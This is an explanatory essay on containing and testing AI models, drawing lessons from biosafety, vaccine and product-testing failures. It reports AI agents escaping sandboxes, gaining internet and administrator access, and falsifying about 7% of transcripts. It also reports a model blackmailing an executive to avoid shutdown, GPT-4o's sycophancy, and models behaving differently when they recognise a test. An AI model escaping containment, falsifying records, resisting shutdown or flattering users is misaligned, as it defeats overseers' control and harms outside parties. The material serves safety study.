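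Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks. This suggests that the problem affects more than one company's models, but the count doesn't show how often such attempts occur or whether any would have got past a well-built barrier.

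OpenAI strengthened its containment after July, but it failed again on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Setting up the work

The hazard assessment should come before the work and start from the worst plausible result. For the virus tested on Wardang Island, that meant asking what besides rabbits could carry it. An AI model is harder to assess because nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do until it has been trained. Developers can partly address this by training smaller models first. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on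 hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

Containment should then match that worst result, which usually requires several barriers. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same weakness opens both, they fail together once in 100. OpenAI had one barrier between agents and another between the agents and the internet, but the shared software service was a way through both. A manager should look for anything that every barrier depends on, such as a common service, a single administrator's password or one overworked technician.

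Someone other than the builders should test the isolation under the conditions in which it will operate. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before July, and the Beijing researchers had a procedure for killing the virus, but neither precaution worked in actual use. Work split between organisations needs particular care because each may assume that the other has checked. A simple test is to try to reach an outside machine from inside the sandbox before putting any agent in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape.

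The records also have to be stored where the product can't alter them. The METR and Redwood investigators evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, though only on a small scale. OpenAI proposes using storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Developers should expose fewer people and systems to the risks of their tests. Janet Parker had no part in the smallpox research, and she would have been safer in another building. Developers of AI agents can limit exposure by removing passwords and shared services the agents don't need and by starting with a small batch. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI could also have removed much of the agents' motive to get out by taking out tasks that appeared impossible, or by rewarding agents for stopping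 when they got stuck. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Theft can release a contained product irrevocably and without anyone's approval. A stolen virus sample can multiply, and a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The usual precautions are to limit access to a few people, require two of them for any transfer and log every copy. An AI model may also be the intruder. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company later quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible and tightened access to weights generally.

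Teams need to set stop conditions before the first alarm, because in the middle of an experiment they can always find a reason to carry on. OpenAI's new rule allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring raises a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家 reports that a central control can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds. The whole response should therefore take about an hour rather than 54 days, provided that the monitoring detects the problem.

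The rules should also specify who may restart the work, and on what evidence. In July, OpenAI stopped after the outage but started again without understanding what had gone wrong. The rules should cover failed attempts too. The newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* argues that a developer should record an incident whenever a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since a failed attempt can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

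### Biosafety levels and safety cases for training

Biology laboratories use four standard biosafety levels to match containment to hazard. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults. Level 2 adds restricted access, and protective cabinets for work likely to create splashes or aerosols. Level 3, for serious diseases that can spread through the air, has sealed rooms with air flowing inwards. At level 4, for deadly agents that often have no vaccine or treatment, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets. A laboratory chooses the level before work starts, based on what it knows about the organism and the planned procedures.

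On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a looser requirement, under which a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The important part is the move from deployment to training, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already said that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop.

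The proposed case covers the model's training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing describes the proposed approval process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that undermines the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

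A safety case suits AI better than a fixed list of equipment would, because the hazard changes during the work. A virus's properties can change too, but a laboratory usually starts with a fair idea of them, and a virus does not look for weaknesses in its containment, as an AI system might. The drawback of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and has a strong interest in its conclusion, whereas an inspector can measure whether a level 3 laboratory has inward airflow. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

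Biosafety levels do not guarantee safety either, as the infection in Taiwan's maximum-containment laboratory showed, but they apply to everything a laboratory does with an organism. OpenAI's guidelines, by contrast, cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to the Indian Express. The company's November policy partly fills that gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

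Only people inside the company have vetoes under the September proposal. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged. None of the four appears to have a veto, so their influence will depend on what they can see and publish.

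### The price of strict containment

Strict containment is expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Many experiments stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Some of the paused experiments were safety research, which OpenAI says it moved first.

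Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the leading companies as locked in a race and improvising their safety methods. On 30 November OpenAI proposed common standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for the proposal.

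A common standard would need a measure of capability that outsiders can check. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Companies can still slow down on their own. Anthropic, for example, delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incidents.

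Containment can also make a test less realistic. After the July breach, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. But a test with those protections in place would be weaker evidence of what the model could do for someone who had removed them. Tests without internet access are also less realistic, because customers' agents will use the internet. OpenAI nevertheless concluded in November that frontier training should have no live internet access for now. Developers can build imitation websites, but tests on them may not find the same faults.

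Monitoring avoids most of this trade-off, because a program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff need not change what the agent does. OpenAI already had such monitors but did not run them on the July tests. It says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A known incident is easier to catch than a new one, but OpenAI did not need to leave the monitors off to keep the tests realistic.

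Imperfect containment raises the question of who should bear the risk. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI treats its training as something that must go ahead while it tries to keep incidents down. He thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. The post argues instead that some damage is acceptable if the company can easily afford to pay for it and does so. That is reasonable for a broken server, whose owner can restore it and send a bill, but not for harm that is permanent or keeps spreading, where Heelan's condition is better.

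## What testing before release can and cannot show

Good containment lets a team test a dangerous product without putting the neighbours at risk, but the team still has to decide how far to trust a clean result. Careful, honest testers sometimes pass products that later hurt people. They may run too few trials to find a rare fault, in which case more trials can help. They may also use a test that measures something else and would not reveal the fault however often they repeated it.

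### What a clean sample rules out

Factories rarely test every unit, partly because testing is expensive and many tests destroy the unit. Instead, they use acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories starting in the 1920s. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of faulty units.

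Suppose the inspector tests 50 heaters from each lot and accepts the lot only if all 50 work. If a fraction p of the heaters is faulty, the lot passes with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. A lot passes about 0.5% of the time if one heater in ten is faulty, 61% of the time if one in a hundred is, and 95% of the time if one in a thousand is. The inspector will therefore reject nearly all lots with many faulty heaters but accept nearly all those in which faults are rare. This is acceptable for ordinary goods, because the shop can replace the occasional faulty one.

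The size of the lot hardly affects these chances. Testing 50 heaters from a lot of 5,000 gives almost the same information about the fault rate as testing 50 from a lot of five million, but at the same fault rate, releasing the larger lot puts a thousand times as many faulty heaters into people's homes.

Testers can turn the calculation round and ask which fault rate would still give n clean trials 5% of the time:

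(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten thousand trials without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 3,333. If people use the product a billion times a day, that rate could mean about 300,000 failures a day.

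| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rates may be zero. How low a limit needs to be depends on how much harm a single error could do. A chatbot could give 300,000 clumsy answers a day without much damage, but even one answer that helped somebody start an epidemic would be too many.

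The rule also requires that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that testers recognise a failure when they see one. If a program produces 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions, the developer may have closer to 100 independent trials, which would put the ceiling at 3%. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. The requirement that trials resemble real use causes the most trouble with AI models, and there is no such simple correction when it isn't met.

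### Live virus in a vaccine that passed its tests

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was made from poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. In April 1955 American officials licensed several companies to make it, including Cutter Laboratories in California. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authorities granted the licence within a day, under political pressure. Cutter's vaccine had passed the required safety tests, but some of it contained live virus.

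Testing a lot of vaccine means taking some of the fluid and looking for live virus in it. If c live particles are scattered at random through each litre and the laboratory tests V litres, it misses them all with this probability:

chance of a clean test = e^(−c × V)

Suppose there is one live particle in every ten litres, so that c is 0.1, and the laboratory tests one litre. The test finds no live virus e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the time. Yet a 1,000-litre lot would hold about 100 live particles, so at one millilitre a dose, about 100 of its million doses would contain live virus. By the rule of three, the laboratory would need to test 3/0.1, or 30, litres to have a 95% chance of finding the virus.

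If a factory makes 30 such lots, about three will fail the test. Throwing those away and shipping the other 27 does almost nothing for safety, because the lots that passed contain as much virus as the ones that failed. A few failed lots are a warning about the whole process, which a manager will miss if they see only the certificates of the lots that passed.

Those numbers are illustrative, and the real fault was probably worse in one respect. Salk had measured how quickly formaldehyde killed the virus and found that the amount left fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He extended the line below the level that any test could detect to decide how long treatment should last. But formaldehyde has more trouble reaching virus inside clumps or stuck to debris, so the line can flatten out below that level. Dhawan and colleagues report that Swedish researchers, including Sven Gard,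 had presented evidence that the procedure did not work, and that Salk did not make the changes they proposed. Clumping also makes a test more likely to miss a given amount of virus, because the particles are concentrated in fewer places.

Treanor (2006), reviewing Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, counts the poorly understood process for killing the virus and the testing scheme among the causes of the disaster.

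About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine over ten days in mid-April. Paralysis in vaccinated children began four to ten days after the injection, so many families had already used the vaccine before the first cases appeared. Cutter's vaccine was off the market by 27 April. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the incident left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. Laboratories later found live virus in seven of eight lots.

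The virus also spread. According to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed 260 cases of polio linked to the vaccine. Of these, 94 were in people who had received the vaccine, 126 in their family members and 40 in other people in the community. Nearly two-thirds of the known victims had never had the injection. If a product can infect other people, a test plan that counts only the expected harm to users will be too small.

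### A harm too rare for the trials

On 31 August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, its first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The worry was that the vaccine might cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. Doctors can often unfold the bowel with an enema of air or fluid, but some infants need surgery.

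CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that in trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. These totals combine 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself.

The rate among vaccinated infants was more than twice the rate in the placebo group, but there were only six cases. About 68% of all the infants were in the vaccine group, so even if the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would occur in that group about 39% of the time. Researchers correctly said that the difference was not statistically significant, but this meant only that nobody could tell from the trials whether the vaccine was harmless or doubled the risk.

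The timing of the cases also hinted at a link to the vaccine. Three of the five vaccinated infants with intussusception had fallen ill six or seven days after a dose, according to CDC's July 1999 report *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after licensing, which turned out to reveal more about the risk than the trials had.

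By 7 July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. Twelve of these infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, fewer than the 14 to 16 expected by chance. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number could have been much higher. Early data from Minnesota and from a Californian health plan also suggested a risk. In California, infants vaccinated within the previous week had 5.7 times the usual rate of intussusception (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 50).

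Although none of this was proof, CDC advised doctors in July to postpone the vaccine, partly because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. The manufacturer stopped distribution that month. On 22 October, after two larger investigations, the advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the vaccine left the market. All 15 infants recovered, although eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel and one lost 18 centimetres of it.

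CDC eventually estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases of intussusception for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. At the lower rate, a trial that gives the vaccine to 7,000 infants will have 0.7 extra cases on average, and about half of such trials will have none. Doctors did record intussusception in the trials, but the trials were too small to establish the risk.

The makers of the next vaccines had to test them much more thoroughly. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes Merck's trial of RotaTeq in about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Most new vaccines are licensed after safety tests on 5,000 to 10,000 people. Half of the infants received a placebo. Study staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed this follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. So few cases were expected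 that losing track of even a handful of sick children could have changed the result.

Merck planned to start with 60,000 infants and expected about eight cases of intussusception in the weeks after a dose if the vaccine was harmless. An independent board reviewed each confirmed case and could recommend stopping the trial as soon as cases were significantly more common among vaccinated infants. In simulations, the trial had a 6% chance of being stopped if the vaccine was harmless and an 85% to 91% chance if it had RotaShield's pattern of risk. To succeed, the trial also had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine did not multiply the risk by more than ten. The first 60,000 infants were not enough to show this, so Merck enrolled another 10,000.

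A tenfold increase is a generous limit, and Heyse and colleagues accept that no single study can prove the absence of risk. The vaccine passed, as did its rival Rotarix after a trial of similar size. Burke, Tate and Parashar explain in *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* (2021) that neither trial was large enough to detect an extra risk below one in 10,000. Researchers in several countries later found that both vaccines cause one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept using the vaccines because they prevent far more illness than they cause.

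Larger trials also do harm, because people go without the product while they wait. The rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq reached the American market in February 2006, more than six years after RotaShield left it. Cortese and Parashar, in *Prevention of Rotavirus Gastroenteritis Among Infants and Children*, estimate that rotavirus put 55,000 to 70,000 American children in hospital each year during the 1990s and early 2000s. RotaTeq's trial accounts for only part of the delay, and no vaccine would have prevented every case. But a manager who asks for ten times as many trials should consider the harm caused by the delay as well as the faults the trials might reveal.

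### A fault that the tests did not measure

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, yet the fault was common enough that users encountered it within days.

OpenAI describes the checks in its own account of the failure. The company ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly to test whether the model would help malicious users. Staff talked to the model at length in sessions they called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

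The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the new version. It later called that the wrong decision.

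People often enjoy flattery, so a test that counts thumbs-up ratings and preferences can record flattery as an improvement. Running OpenAI's A/B test on ten times as many users would probably have produced the same wrong answer with more confidence. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update, so the test partly measured something the model had learned to maximise. The update included several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

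The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. It rolled the release back on Monday and Tuesday. The response delay was therefore about five days from the first exposure, and the company spent much of that time discovering a fault that the testers had partly noticed before release.

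OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the test results are good. That is sensible, but the company doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they usually do, a rule that lets any hunch stop a release will not last long. It would be better to measure what testers suspect. For example, OpenAI could have taken a few dozen conversations in which the user was plainly wrong, run them on the old and new versions of the model, and counted how often each version agreed with the user.

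A team can check whether a test would detect a particular fault by running it on a product known to have that fault. A vaccine laboratory can add a small, known amount of live virus to a sample and test it. An AI developer can train a model to flatter people and then run the usual evaluations on it. If the faulty version passes, a clean result for the real product is no evidence that the fault is absent, however many trials were run.

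### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. An engineer who also records how hot each heater's switch gets can learn something from every heater, including those that never catch fire. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models, so that a test with no failures can still reveal a risk of failures at a larger scale.

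A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the query many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

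The next step is to see how those highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. For a query with elicitation probability p, the method calculates a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. The method takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set. In this forecast, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's −log p by the same factor, which is less than 1.

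Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

- worst of 10,000 queries: exponent 2.67, or about one success in 460 attempts
- worst of 100,000 queries: exponent 1.78, or about one success in 60 attempts

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure. The forecast would still show that a deployment a hundred times larger is likely to include a query that causes a failure fairly often.

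The overall chance of at least one failure depends on all the queries together:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The overall risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, just as a pathogen escape becomes likely when enough fairly safe laboratories operate for enough years.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all models and test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. It is better for a forecast to be too high than too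 low, because a low one gives false reassurance.

Those tests mostly measured the probability of one specific answer, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that would indicate dangerous information. They predicted whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

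They also forecast whether a model told to take on various jobs and personalities would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 on questions where the small test had shown no bad choice, the cases where a developer would need the forecast.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their approach after each refusal, as a determined attacker would. Deliberately searching for failures is a separate task. The forecasts also rest on ten scores, so one unusual query can shift the line substantially.

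Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means six factors of ten, about twice the distance they checked. Salk's line also looked straight as far as anyone could measure it. A developer should take an alarming forecast seriously, but a reassuring one is a weak justification for an irreversible release.

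### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars used their full pollution controls in the laboratory, but on the road they could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed this discrepancy, which researchers had found by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

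Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests and cheat on them, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. This can happen because tests often share features, such as an invented company or an unrealistically convenient opportunity to misbehave.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The difference doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because whatever led the model to one conclusion may also have affected what it did next.

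Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that year, gave better evidence that recognising a test can cause a model to behave better. The model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity that they associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. The suppression may also have disturbed other things in the model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a developer who tests only the unmodified model could overestimate how well it will behave in use.

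A model that takes its situation for a test may be unusually careful because examiners seem to be watching, or reckless because nothing seems to be at stake. In 2026, Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems after mistaking those systems for part of a simulation. Because the effect can go either way, developers can't correct for it just by adding a fixed safety margin to their results.

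Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, with the users' permission and identifying details removed. They can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The closest they can get to testing in real use is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a small, closely watched release. This works only if they can still stop the release when the two differ.

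### Whether AI tests can work like crash tests

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally to relying on AI tests, arguing that a safety test is useful only with a causal theory that connects it to untested cases. In a crash test, the theory is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because the forces are smaller. Researchers running drug trials similarly rely on biology and pharmacology to decide which patients to include and how to adjust doses for body weight.

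Modern AI models come with no such theory. They learn statistical patterns by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably say which features of a request produce a particular answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a mixture of safe and dangerous requests. All the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refused only requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked without using that word. The regulator could not tell from the score which rule the toy had learned. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark of any size can currently establish how a model will behave in future.

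That conclusion is too strong. If testers draw a random sample of real requests, they can estimate the failure rate for requests of that kind, and apply the rule of three, without knowing anything about the mechanism. In 1999 nobody had an established explanation of how RotaShield caused intussusception, but investigators could measure the risk and act on it. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that approved drugs have side effects that nobody can explain. A random sample would probably also reveal the toy's flaw, since many children would ask for dangerous things without saying "help".

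Causal theories can mislead testers too. The airbags in American cars of the 1990s had to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt in a severe crash. They inflated with so much force that they killed well over a hundred people, many of them children, in slow crashes that were otherwise survivable. Newton's law correctly implies that people are thrown forward with less force in a slower crash, but the airbag added a danger that did not shrink with the speed of the car.

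Test results are a less reliable guide when conditions change. Testing a model on a sample of last month's requests does little to predict what an attacker will try next, or what will happen when a company connects the model to its bank account. An engineer can often calculate how a car will behave with a heavier load, but an AI developer usually has to run a new test. Developers should therefore state which users, tools and tasks their results cover, and treat anything else as untested.

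Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to approve what the model does in high-risk uses, and would have suppliers of low-risk products warn users about failures the suppliers can't fully prevent. Human approval may work for a decision about bail or welfare payments, if the official has the time and confidence to reject the model's output. It can't cover a general chatbot, where risky requests are mixed in with everything else. Checking a billion answers a day at ten seconds each would take about 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

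## Assessing deliberate misuse

A chatbot's defect rate predicts how often ordinary customers will get a dangerous answer, but not how often someone seeking one will. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million, a customer who asks ten ordinary questions a day will get such an answer about once in 270 years. Someone who wants the answer can search for a question that produces it, ask that question as often as they like and share it with others.

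Testing a random sample of heaters or prompts can show roughly how common accidents are, because accidents arise more or less at random in ordinary use. An adversary instead searches for the worst case. Ten thousand trials without a failure put a limit on the likely failure rate in ordinary use, but not on what a determined person might find. Repairs also help less against misuse than against accidents. If a developer fixes 99 of 100 equally common flaws, accidents fall by 99%, but an adversary can still exploit the remaining flaw.

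A product can also pass every quality check and still be dangerous because it works. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, experimented with their drug-design software, which normally steered away from molecules likely to be toxic. They had it search for toxic molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, it generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The experiment showed how easily someone could turn the software to a harmful purpose. An inspection for defects would have found none, because predicting toxicity is part of designing a safe drug. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment didn't show that the new ones were poisonous or that anyone could produce them.

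### One misuse among many users

Let p be the chance that one user seriously misuses a product in a year, and N the number of users. If users act independently, the chance of at least one serious misuse follows the same formula as the chance of a laboratory escape:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of a million users independently has a one-in-a-million chance of successfully misusing a product, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Cutting each user's chance tenfold lowers the overall chance to about 9.5%. If the number of users then grows tenfold, the overall chance returns to 63%, so a fast-growing supplier has to keep improving its safeguards to hold the risk steady.

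Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the same argument without the formula. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his fear that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". It also quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks people should first ask why terrorism is so rare, and answers that most people don't want to commit it. The article adds that those who do rarely have the skill for a biological attack. The two views need not conflict, since Manheim is explaining why p has been tiny and Amodei fears that AI will raise it for a very large N.

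Estimating p is the hard part, because biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to count from. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, some of them experts in biosecurity or virology and the rest superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked each person for the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

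If the whole 0.3% came from misuse of a single product with a billion users, p would be about three in a trillion. By the rule of three, confirming a figure that low would take a trillion user-years without an incident.

Users also differ greatly in how likely they are to cause serious harm. If ten people in a million each have a one-in-ten chance of causing it and everybody else has none, the average p is still one in a million, and the chance that at least one person causes serious harm is 65%. Stopping five of the ten dangerous users would cut that chance to 41%, while turning away half of the harmless users would not change it.

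Users also do not act independently, because one person's discovery can reach everyone. Suppose that p is normally one in ten million for each of a million users, but that each year there is a 5% chance that somebody publishes a way round the safeguards, which raises everyone's p to one in 100,000. The chance of at least one serious misuse in a year is then about 14%. Putting the average p into the formula would give 45%, which overstates how often a year has any serious misuse and obscures how many a bad year can bring. A year with a published bypass brings ten on average, compared with 0.1 in a normal year, and would overwhelm a supplier prepared to handle only one incident at a time.

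### Who might try, and what stops them

Since nobody can measure p directly, an assessor has to start with who might misuse the product and what they want. RAND (2026), an American think-tank, points out that different people call for different defences. Restricting access to materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group or a state can get around these restrictions, and may care more about the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught.

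Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, separates help with known chemical or biological weapons from help with new ones. A model crosses the company's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons. It crosses the CB-2 threshold, for new weapons, if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

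Public debate has focused on novices, perhaps too much. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had broken its rules with work that might support biological weapons. All the users were researchers outside the United States, and the company closed their accounts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing The Guardian, reports that experts see organisations that already have resources as the more immediate risk. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the expertise such groups already have. An assessor who tests the product only on novices would miss how much it helps these groups.

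For each group, the assessor should then find the limiting step, where most attempts fail. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the information it needs, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 1% chance of doing the practical work. If the three are independent, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A product that supplies perfect information can at most double that, by raising the chance of getting the information from 50% to 100%. A product that raises the chance of doing the practical work to 10% makes success ten times as likely.

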